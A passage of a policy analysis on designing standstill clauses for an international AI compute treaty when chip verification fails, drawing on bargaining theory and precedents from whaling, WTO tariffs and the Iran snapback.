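The last two rows hold the safety benefit fixed at 5, which is generous. If B's safety benefit shrank in step with A's restart, A would need to resume only about 71 per cent to remove B's gain, which is still far too much. A restart can also make A content with the delay, since A no longer loses anything at 50 per cent and gains 10 units a day at 83 per cent.

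It would be better to give B less control over the repair. If engineers can fix the flaw and a neutral body can accept the result without B's help, B's preference for delay does little harm.

### Holding out for better terms

Parties may delay even when both lose from it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that would both benefit from cooperating but disagree about which of two deals to adopt. Each waits for the other to give in, though waiting hurts both. Once one concedes, they still have to enforce the deal.

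His main finding is that caring more about the future makes a deal easier to enforce but harder to reach. States that value the future have more to lose if cooperation collapses, so they are less tempted to cheat. But they also expect to live with the terms for a long time, so it is worth holding out for better ones. If the states don't settle immediately, the expected wait is:

expected wait = stake ÷ [discount rate × (1 + both sides' yearly costs of waiting − stake)]

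The stake is the yearly difference between the two deals, and the discount rate measures how much less the states value benefits that arrive a year later. In one of Fearon's examples, the stake is 1, each state loses 5 per year of waiting, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The expected wait is one year, and there is about a 63 per cent chance that the states agree within that year. If each state lost only 1 per year, the expected wait would rise to five years.

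These lengths depend on invented numbers, but measures that make a freeze less burdensome, such as leaving some chips on for customers, may also make it last longer. Such measures are probably still worth having, but they make it more important to decide the terms of repair in advance.

A and B might disagree, for example, about whether inspectors should replace the broken attestation. If the answer would bind them for the rest of the treaty, both would bargain hard. Fearon finds that states settle faster when the benefits at stake are short-lived. A treaty could therefore make any emergency check temporary and state that it sets no precedent for the permanent one.

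Fearon's model has only two possible deals, and he acknowledges that real states can usually offer compromises. It is unclear from bargaining theory whether offering compromises shortens the wait. A more important difference is that both sides in his model lose while they wait, whereas B gains in the example above. B therefore has no reason to give in, and better terms for the repair may not help.

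Third, the parties may talk without meaning to agree. When verification breaks down, cheating can go unnoticed for longer, and Fearon shows that this makes agreements harder to enforce. If A and B believe that no repair would make cheating visible enough, neither has a reason to negotiate seriously, although both may keep attending the meetings.

### Hidden work and hidden delay

Secret work during a standstill makes delay more attractive to the party doing it. If B secretly continued 4 of its 10 units of daily progress, its result would rise from +25 to +29, and A's would fall from −15 to −19. If A secretly continued more than half of its normal work, it too would gain from each extra day, as long as the safety benefit stayed the same. Delay also gives a small hidden site more time to finish a forbidden run.

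In the model, B has a reason to cause a failure as well as prolong one. It could plant a flaw, or exaggerate a minor one until the parties had to stop. A, by contrast, loses 15 units on each day of a standstill, so if its engineers discovered a flaw first, it might prefer to say nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government that fails to report a violation on its territory could be suspected of complicity. A treaty could apply the same idea to flaws, although this would require good evidence of when the government found out.

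Repair effort is even harder to observe than hidden computing. Suppose B's chipmaker could fix the flaw in 20 days with its best engineers, or in 90 with a small team of beginners. A would see only that the work was unfinished. B could truthfully report that its staff were working every day, and outsiders would have trouble proving that better staff had been available.

### When the repair would expose secrets

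A party may also want the verification layer to stay broken because a working one would reveal too much. In the model, A would prefer the standstill to a repair if the restored checks exposed secrets worth more than 15 units a day to it. A might have this preference even if it had obeyed every limit.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a tradeoff in monitoring has prevented many arms control agreements. In their model, monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating. But if it reveals too much about the monitored state's weaknesses, the other state may prefer to attack or arm itself instead of keeping the deal. When no level of monitoring satisfies both requirements, no agreement is possible. Their appendix shows that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

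A and B must have found a level of monitoring they could both accept when they signed their treaty, but if one layer of verification breaks, there may no longer be one. Chip attestation, for example, can confirm some facts without letting a foreign inspector into the building. If attestation fails and the only substitute is a team of inspectors with wide access, that may give B enough assurance but still be unacceptable to A.

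Iraq is the most worrying example, because other governments misread its motives. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security. The office that guarded him also hid the weapons programmes, so inspectors could not investigate the hiding without learning how he was protected. He had reason to fear this, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

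Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war without this conflict between transparency and security. This is hard to establish because the war had several causes, but the case shows that refusing access is weak evidence of cheating when the refusing party has other secrets in the same place. An AI data centre may easily have such secrets, including valuable models and military customers.

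A party may want to delay the repair to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. A government whose chips were less capable than its rival believed might oppose a repair for the same reason.

Better technology can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at almost any Soviet missile site, but later realised it could not accept the same inspections at its own sites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower checks. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. American officials understood that this would let the Soviet Union hide some violations, but considered it good enough. A test of a repaired chip could likewise show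 both parties only whether the chip had passed.

### Joint teams, milestones and substitute checks

A joint repair team could include engineers from the chipmaker, a neutral laboratory and both parties. It would make stalling harder, because A's engineers would see how many people B had assigned and what they were doing. It would also create a serious security risk, since anyone who understands the flaw well enough to repair it may know how to attack other chips that have it.

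The parties could reduce this risk by letting the chipmaker write the repair while the joint team reproduces the flaw and tests the repair. They could also use a fully neutral team, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a third party helps only if both states trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies. States may lack that trust because spies infiltrated the inspections in Iraq.

Milestones would divide the repair into tasks that the other party can check. A schedule for a flaw in attestation might look like this:

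| Deadline | Duty | How the other party can check |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Seal the logs and hand over 50 affected chips | Inspectors receive them |
| Day 7 | Provide a test that reproduces the flaw | Both parties' engineers run it |
| Day 14 | Propose a patch, or explain why the hardware has to change | A neutral laboratory reviews the proposal |
| Day 30 | Pass the agreed test on randomly chosen chips | Inspectors draw the sample |

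The acceptance test needs a fixed pass mark, or B could keep asking for more proof. Inspectors who test 300 of A's chips at random and find that all pass can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are still faulty. One per cent of A's stock is 5,000 chips, which would take about 19 months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they could complete a forbidden run in about six days, so the sample would have to be much larger.

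Milestones have little effect if nothing happens when a party misses one. Fearon describes how negotiators in world trade talks regularly ignored their own deadlines. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the important concessions came just before the US government's negotiating authority expired in 1967. But two rounds later, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass. A date that the late party can easily extend is therefore unlikely to change its behaviour.

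An agreed substitute check would limit B's gain more directly. If the substitute took effect on day 14 and the standstill ended, B could gain at most 350 units by stalling. One candidate is the bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart describe, which they consider harder to fake than some other measures. The parties should choose and test the substitute while the original layer still works, because B could reject anything proposed during the failure.

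The substitute should also be slightly inconvenient for both sides. If A found bandwidth limits less intrusive than attestation, it might never finish the repair. The parties could prevent this by adding frequent inspections until attestation was working again.

### Counting unmonitored computing as training

The parties could also agree to treat computing that nobody can verify as prohibited training. This follows from the checks Baker and colleagues design, in which a party shows compliance by accounting for all its large-scale computing. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, applies a similar assumption to hardware. Under Article V(7), broken or surplus chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, so a party gains little by falsely reporting a chip as scrap.

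The parties would add up the unverified chip-hours, and the chips would have to be switched off before the total was enough for a forbidden run. If A left 50,000 chips on, it would need 58 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or perhaps 23 with a faster number format. The treaty should therefore require the shutdown well below the 58-day total, perhaps at a third of it, which A's chips would reach after 19 days.

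This approach resembles the American rule that fills gaps in a power plant's emissions data with unfavourable values, except that A could not buy more hours the way a plant can buy emissions allowances. The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to prove what the chips were doing. A party that can restore verification has a strong reason to do so before its hours run out.

But the rule works badly if the other party controls the repair. If B is blocking the repair of A's attestation, B gains from every chip A has to switch off. The count should therefore pause once A has done everything on the schedule and is waiting for B. A long pause would be dangerous because A's chips would still be running without verification, so a neutral body would need to test the repair within days.

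The rule would also stop a lot of harmless work. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write that states generally want to limit military technology without giving up valuable civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the interwar period could have made armies easier to monitor by taking the extreme step of banning all motor vehicles, but civilians would probably have lost too much. Under MIRI's training limit, A's full stock would use up its unverified hours in less than an hour and a half, so the rule would amount to an immediate shutdown.

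### Difficulty or stalling?

An honest party can fail to find a repair, but it can usually still hand over chips, preserve records and answer questions. The treaty should therefore treat these duties differently from technical results. B needs a good explanation if it misses the day-2 deadline for delivering 50 chips, but a patch that fails on day 30, after B has delivered them, is only weak evidence of its intentions.

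Other signs can help show whether B is stalling. Engineers elsewhere could say whether the problem looks as hard as B claims. B may have repaired similar flaws quickly when its own customers needed them fixed. B might also attach unrelated demands to the repair, as Russia did when it linked New START inspections to American support for Ukraine.

A party with secrets needs to be able to refuse a particular inspection, provided it offers another way to answer the same question within a few days. If B refused to show its source code but let a neutral laboratory test the finished patch, A should not treat the refusal as stalling. If B rejected every method, A would have more reason to suspect stalling, though Iraq's example suggests that A could still be wrong.

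Penalties based on proof of stalling would have to be large, because proof is hard to get. If investigators could prove stalling on only 40 per cent of the days when it happened, the penalty would have to exceed 62.5 units for each proven day to remove B's gain. With that penalty, an honest party wrongly blamed on one day in ten would lose an average of more than 6 units a day. A would lose this on top of the 15 it was already losing, even though it had reason to hurry. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that frequent false alarms in monitoring make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even when it complies.

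A daily charge that does not depend on fault would avoid this problem. At 25 units, it would take back only what B gained from the delay, and an honest B would be no worse off than if the repair had been on time. But nobody knows the correct figure, and B would deny that it was gaining anything. A charge based on a rough estimate might still help, though B could leave the treaty if the charge became too high.

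For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest gradually more severe steps, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to more intrusive checks, temporary pauses and partial penalties. Under a standstill the pause has already begun, so the parties have fewer steps left. When it's unclear whether B is having difficulty or stalling, the best response is probably to move the work to a neutral laboratory after a fixed number of missed deadlines and begin using the agreed substitute. Neither step requires anyone to decide that B acted in bad faith.

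B could still refuse to give the laboratory what it needs or claim that the substitute is unsafe. More engineering would not settle that dispute. The outcome would depend mainly on whether the treaty keeps the chips off or lets them restart when the parties disagree.

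## When should a standstill expire, be renewed or escalate?

Suppose a review date arrives and Party A and Party B still disagree about whether the repair works. The treaty can provide for one of four default outcomes: the freeze lapses, continues, tightens, or ends together with the rest of the treaty. The parties can agree on something else before the deadline, but each will compare any offer with what it would get by waiting, so the default affects the negotiations from the first day.

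### Who gains from each default

| Default outcome | What happens on the deadline | Who gains bargaining power as it nears |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | The chips restart, although nobody has repaired the checks | The party that loses more from the freeze, here A |
| Continuation | The chips stay off | The party that loses less from the freeze, here B |
| Tightening | More chips go off, or more intrusive inspections begin | The party that can more easily tolerate the harsher terms |
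| Release | The treaty's limits end for both parties | The party that would win a race, probably A |

If the freeze lapses, A only has to wait, and it could demand weaker inspections in return for an extension. The ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would still apply, but B could not verify compliance. If the freeze continues, B can wait instead, and in the earlier delay model B even gained from each extra day.

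Which party a tighter standstill hurts more depends on the step chosen. Suppose each party has kept 50,000 chips running. Switching those off would idle a tenth of A's stock and half of B's, so B would have a stronger reason to settle before the deadline. If the harsher step is a permanent team of inspectors, the party with fewer secrets gains the advantage instead. A drafter can therefore choose a step that puts pressure on whichever party the freeze has spared.

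Release favours A because B would need about 29 days for a run that A could finish in six. B might accept poor terms to avoid that race. Release also gives any party that regrets signing the treaty a reason to obstruct the repair, since that party would be free of the treaty once the deadline passed.

### Whaling: a freeze that continued

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets whaling rules, voted 25 to 7 to pause commercial whaling. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set all commercial catch limits at zero for the 1986 coastal season, the 1985/86 season on the open sea, "and thereafter". The full text, which the California Coastal Commission (2010) quotes, required the whaling commission to assess the pause's effects on whale stocks by 1990 and "consider modification of this provision".

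The review date posed no risk to supporters of the freeze, because the words "and thereafter" kept the limits at zero unless members changed them. A change needs three quarters of the votes cast, so slightly more than a quarter can block one. The International Whaling Commission's *Circular Communication to Commissioners and Contracting Governments* (1990) shows that the Commission moved the dates in its tables forward to the next season when it met in July 1990. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) explains that the same update was necessary that year because the meeting had not modified the zero limits. The moratorium is still in force, 36 years after the review was due.

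Scientists did much of the technical work that a restart would have needed, and in 1994 the Commission accepted a new method for calculating safe catches. Members then argued about the inspectors and observers who would enforce it, and those talks stalled in 2006. A and B could easily stall in the same way if they repaired the attestation but then disagreed about which extra inspections should come with it.

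The countries that wanted to hunt whales had little to bargain with inside the International Whaling Commission (IWC). Japan asked for an interim quota of 50 minke whales for its coastal communities, and in 1999 members again refused (IWC, 2000). A compromise proposal would have allowed limited catches for ten years while members settled their wider dispute (IWC, 2010). Members failed to agree on it, and the hardest points were catch limits and international trade.

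Whaling countries could still escape the zero catch limits in other ways. The convention lets a member opt out of an amendment by objecting to it in time. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1985) record Japan's request for a footnote stating that the zero limits did not bind governments that maintained their objections. Japan later withdrew its objection, but it left the Commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

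Many members had come to oppose commercial whaling on principle, so for them the moratorium was a success. But the moratorium is a poor model for a freeze meant to end when a sensor is repaired. If A believed that B could keep A's chips off indefinitely, A would probably start planning to leave the treaty.

### E-commerce duties: a ban that lapsed

Since 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads and streamed films. The promise was temporary, and members renewed it roughly every two years at their ministerial conferences. Renewal required consensus, so any member could make it lapse by refusing.

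The World Trade Organization's ban on e-commerce tariffs had to be renewed every two years, which gave sceptics regular bargaining power. India and some other developing countries argued that the ban cost them revenue. TechCentral's *WTO showdown looms over e-commerce tariff moratorium* cites a UN estimate that developing countries lost up to $10 billion in 2017, and an OECD finding that sales taxes could largely replace the lost revenue. The United States wanted a permanent ban to avoid this repeated bargaining.

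Before the March 2026 conference in Cameroon, WTO members had four proposals to choose from. Two would have made the ban on ecommerce tariffs permanent, and two would have extended it until the next conference. In *WTO debates five-year extension of global ban on ecommerce tariffs*, Nandi quotes US trade representative Jamieson Greer as saying his country was "not interested in another temporary extension".

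The United States moved towards a compromise. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reports that 164 members agreed to extend the ban on e-commerce tariffs to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. Brazil had proposed a shorter one. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the failure to disagreement over the length. The ban expired on 30 March, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

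The members therefore lost the ban even though almost all of them wanted some version of it. They held out for better terms, as in Fearon's model, and this time the deadline passed before they agreed. A treaty could avoid this by automatically extending a freeze for a short period, perhaps 30 days, whenever the parties agree that it should continue but disagree about how long.

Supporters quickly found partial replacements. PwC (2026) notes that 66 members with about 70 per cent of world trade went ahead with an interim agreement that includes a ban on these duties. In May the United States and more than a dozen other countries launched their own pact, according to Business Standard's *US and 18 WTO members reach consensus on not imposing ecom duties* (2026). *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the WTO's General Council met for two days in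 early October without deciding anything about the wider ban, which remained lapsed.

The lapse has probably done little immediate harm. According to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), countries are unlikely to impose duties at once because collecting them would be difficult. A government that imposed a duty could also remove it later. A and B would have less time, because the chips could restart within hours, and neither government could recall a finished model. They also could not form a smaller group of willing countries if one of the two refused.

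### Iran: penalties that returned automatically

In 2015 the UN Security Council endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran in Resolution 2231, which lifted earlier UN sanctions but included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them. Once a participant in the deal notified the Council of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* explains that the drafters designed snapback this way to prevent a veto. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions. Under snapback, Iran's supporters needed a resolution to stop the sanctions, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution.

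Both the deal and the resolution were due to expire on 18 October 2025, as Iran International reported. After that, Britain, France and Germany would no longer be able to use snapback to threaten Iran with sanctions. They had warned that they would act if talks and inspections made no progress by the end of August, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. They triggered the 30-day period on 28 August, 51 days before the expiry date.

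According to The Diplomatic Insight's *E3 Urges Iran to Accept Sanctions Delay Proposal* (2025), Britain, France and Germany also offered to extend the sanctions deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, answered concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They did not think Iran's Cairo agreement with the IAEA was enough.

On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief. China and Russia then proposed a six-month extension, to 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). Iran International's *UN rejects Russian-Chinese push to delay Iran sanctions snapback* (2025) reported that the proposal failed on 26 September by four votes to nine, with two abstentions. The sanctions returned the next evening. The Europeans said Iran had not engaged seriously with their offer. Iran's foreign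 minister, Abbas Araghchi, said his government had made good and workable proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

Snapback restored sanctions as its drafters intended, but it did not bring the inspectors back. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement that November, and Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions. The sanctions may not have been the main cause of the lost access, because Iran had already restricted inspections after the attacks in June. Still, the case shows a weakness of tightening, because the Europeans could restore sanctions by themselves but needed Iran's cooperation to resume inspections.

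An automatic penalty should not give A or B a reason to expel the inspectors who are confirming that its chips are off. It would be safer to tighten the freeze in ways that the remaining checks can already confirm, such as unplugging more chips.

### Ending on a date or on a test

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines how a whole agreement to limit AI should end. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens a limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement permanently. He surveyed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none that specified what had to be achieved for the treaty to end. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

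He judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has many precedents, but he rates its accuracy as low because AI might not be safe by the chosen date. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks the danger more accurately but is harder to verify.

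A standstill should be easier to end well than a pause that lasts until AI in general is safe. The parties only need to know whether a verification layer works again, which engineers can test much more readily than general safety. The standstill can therefore end based on a test that is both fairly accurate and fairly easy to verify.

Finke mainly warns that, under a fixed date, developers who expect no renewal could spend the remaining time preparing to expand. Companies would also know when to lobby their governments. Navies did something similar before the Second World War. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan extended a ban on starting new battleships to the end of 1936. Japan later gave notice that it would leave the system of naval limits, so the other countries knew the restrictions were ending. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937.

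Britain broke no rule by preparing, and neither did the Soviet Union before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. If a standstill ends when the checks pass a repair test, A's developers can still prepare, but they know the end date less precisely, and the checks are working again by the time the developers restart. This removes much of the danger of a sudden restart, but whoever prepared best still has an advantage.

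Conditions other than dates can be manipulated. Finke considers relaxing limits after a period without AI accidents, but warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one. Similarly, B could prolong a standstill by repeatedly announcing new flaws in A's attestation. A treaty should therefore postpone the restart only for flaws that a neutral laboratory can reproduce.

For the agreement as a whole, Finke recommends five years of limits while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties cannot agree on its proposals, they can extend the limits by two years or end them. A party that prefers to end the agreement is in a strong position, because the others need its consent to extend the limits. If unanimity seems too unlikely, he suggests letting a chosen subset of members decide, but for A and B there is no useful subset.

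Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies treaty design, has a more favourable view of limited terms. She argued in 2001 that they help states that don't know who will gain most from an agreement. The states can try it, learn how it works for each of them and then renegotiate. But renegotiation takes a lot of work, and states learn little from a short trial if the results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this argument because its members agreed to an initial 25-year term and then extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

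Koremenos's reasoning suggests that reviews should follow new information. A and B should learn within two or three weeks whether they need a software patch or new hardware, so a review after about 30 days would be useful. After that, they might learn little more for months during a hardware repair, and monthly reviews would mostly give each side another chance to reopen the terms.

### An exception that costs something

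A strict freeze may fail because one party suddenly needs its chips, perhaps for a cyber emergency or an epidemic. The party may break the treaty if it has no exception for emergencies, but may claim emergencies too often if using the exception has no consequences.

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modeled escape clauses in trade agreements in 2001. A government that has promised low tariffs may come under sudden pressure to protect an industry. In their model, an escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach and more likely to last, as long as using it carries a penalty. The penalty has to be high enough to discourage routine use but low enough that a government under severe pressure accepts it rather than leaving the agreement.

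A standstill could allow an exception to a party that makes a payment and accepts an extra inspection. Suppose A may switch on 20,000 additional chips for ten days if it pays twice what the chips earn into a neutral fund and admits inspectors to the hall that houses them. A would not do this merely to please its customers. But a secret training run might be worth far more than any plausible fee, so the treaty must also limit the amount of computing. In ten days those chips could perform at most about a sixth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, even with a faster number format. A could complete the run if it used the exception six times, so one use per standstill seems about right.

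Withdrawal is the broadest exception, and the main constraint on it is usually the notice period. Finke suggests four months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined (28th percentile). Scher and colleagues require 12 months. Even four months is much longer than the six days A needs for a forbidden run, so the freeze must stay in force during the notice period.

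### Repair times and AI progress

A deadline that suits a software patch would be much too short for a hardware repair. Engineers might finish a simple patch in days, while a difficult one could take a month or two to test and install. Scher and colleagues estimate that retrofitting existing chips would take one to two years, and they cite a figure of about four years for producing new chips with secure monitoring built in. Both figures are for mechanisms that do not fully exist yet, so the real times could easily be longer.

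AI research would not stand still during the repair. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, a group of chips that a treaty leaves on would become more dangerous every month, even if nobody added to it:

time needed after *t* years = time needed at the start ÷ 3^*t*

The table applies this to 50,000 chips, which at the start would need 58 days for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The last column shows how many chips a party could leave on while keeping the 58 days of protection.

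| Length of the standstill | Time for 50,000 chips to match a 10²⁶ FLOP run of today | Chips that would still need 58 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 48 days | 42,000 |
| 1 year | 19 days | 17,000 |
| 18 months | 11 days | 10,000 |
| 2 years | 6 days | 6,000 |
| 4 years | 17 hours | 600 |

These numbers are only a rough guide. Researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so a freeze on training would probably slow progress. But improvements can come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. For this reason, they would restrict some AI research. A standstill without such restrictions needs to reduce the amount of chip use it allows over time.

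An 18-month freeze would also be much longer than the seven-month American lead over China. If B secretly continued at its normal speed while A stopped, it could catch up before the repair was half finished. Countries outside the treaty are an even clearer problem, since they would be free to continue. The outsider in the earlier example, which started 24 months behind the United States, would be only six months behind it by the end of the freeze and about a month ahead of China.

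### An illustrative clause

The clause below is for A and B's treaty, which sets a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. It assumes they have already appointed a neutral technical office and a neutral laboratory. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Either party may start a standstill by giving a technical reason to believe that a verification layer no longer works. Both parties then have 12 hours to comply. If the technical office does not confirm the problem within 72 hours, the chips may restart, and the party that raised the alarm may not use this power again for six months. Nobody has to prove fault.
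2. Each party may leave 50,000 H100-equivalents on for the first ten days and 2,000 after that. Both parties stop all training, and inspectors seal new chips. Each party may use one emergency exception of 20,000 chips for ten days, at the cost described above.
3. Both parties preserve their records. The party whose company made the faulty part delivers samples by day 2, a test that reproduces the flaw by day 7, and by day 14 either a patch or an explanation of why the hardware must change. If it misses two of these dates, the neutral laboratory takes over the repair.
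4. The parties review the standstill on days 30 and 90, and every 90 days after that. They may loosen it only if both agree.
5. The standstill ends when the laboratory has tested 300 randomly chosen chips from each party and all of them pass. It publishes the result within five days. Only a new flaw that the laboratory can reproduce may delay the restart.
6. If the standstill has not ended by day 90, each party must switch off its remaining chips, except in halls that use an agreed substitute check. The substitute consists of bandwidth limits and resident inspectors, which the parties test before the treaty enters into force. Chips in those halls may serve customers but may not train models. Neutral inspectors take part if the other party refuses to send its own.
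7. After 12 months without restoration, either party may leave the treaty with four months' notice. The freeze continues until the notice ends.

The default therefore changes over time. The freeze stays unchanged until day 90, then tightens for a party that rejects the substitute and loosens for one that accepts it. Release becomes possible only after a year. B has less reason to wait under this schedule because it cannot keep A's customer service off by refusing to cooperate.

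### A 60-day repair

Suppose the flaw is in software. The chipmaker delivers the samples and test on time and proposes a patch on day 14. Engineers install it, and all the chips in the laboratory's sample pass on day 60.

Before the restart, A could have misused its declared chips in three periods. It had 12 hours with its full stock, ten days with 50,000 chips and 50 days with 2,000. Together these come to:

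(0.5 × 500,000) + (10 × 50,000) + (50 × 2,000) = 850,000 chip-days

A 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 2.9 million chip-days at the speed assumed earlier, or perhaps 1.15 million with a faster number format. Even with the faster format, A could have completed only about three quarters of a run, so the clause has served its main purpose. However, A's idle hardware would have cost about $1 billion at the rate estimated earlier, and most of its customers would have lost service from the first day.

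The clause could still fail if A had a hidden site. Over 60 days, 10,000 undeclared chips would add 600,000 chip-days, bringing the total to 1.45 million. If A secretly moved its partly trained model between the declared and hidden chips, it could use the faster number format to finish a forbidden run before the standstill ended. Lowering the allowance to 20,000 chips for the first ten days would bring the total back to 1.15 million, about what a complete run needs. A drafter who thought hidden sites of this size were likely would have to allow almost no chips to run.

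### An 18-month repair

Now suppose the flaw is in the silicon. The chipmaker explains this on day 14, and everyone cooperates on a retrofit that takes 18 months, which is in the middle of Scher and colleagues' estimated range. On day 90 the substitute check begins, and A restarts the roughly 170,000 chips it needs to serve its customers.

The substitute would have to work extremely well. Over the remaining 15 months, those chips would provide about 78 million chip-days. A forbidden run would take less than 4 per cent of that, and bandwidth limits do little to slow reinforcement learning. Inspectors would have to notice if A diverted one chip in 27, while better algorithms made each chip more useful. The parties could keep fewer chips on, but A's companies would then lose customers for more than a year.

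Paragraph 7 also works badly here. After 12 months either party could give notice and be free at month 16, two months before an honest repair was finished. The drafters could delay this right to month 24 if the laboratory certifies that the repair is on schedule. But a country outside the treaty would meanwhile be catching up, and both governments might feel unable to wait. If the repair required new chips and took four years, even the delay to month 24 would be too short.

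### A stalled repair

In the hardest case, B's chipmaker misses the first two dates and the neutral laboratory takes over on day 7. B then refuses to hand over the chip's design files, citing national security. Without the files, the laboratory can test chips but cannot repair them.

The substitute limits the damage from day 90 onward. A accepts it and serves its customers again, whatever B does. B has less incentive to stall than before, but it still has some because A cannot train new models that would make it a stronger rival.

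B might change its mind as month 12 approaches, because if A left the treaty, A could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run more than three weeks before B. Negotiators often make concessions just before a deadline, so B might produce the design files in month 11. The deadline would work only if B believed A was willing to end the treaty. If A feared a race as much as B did, B could ignore the deadline and keep stalling.

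The clause fails completely if B wants to leave. B could obstruct the repair for a year and then qualify to leave on four months' notice, whereas a treaty like MIRI's would normally require 12 months' notice and the removal of B's chips. The drafters could deny the shorter notice to a party that had refused the laboratory's requests, but B could still leave under the treaty's ordinary withdrawal rules. Once either party gave notice, both would know exactly when the freeze would end and would have at least four months to prepare their first training runs.
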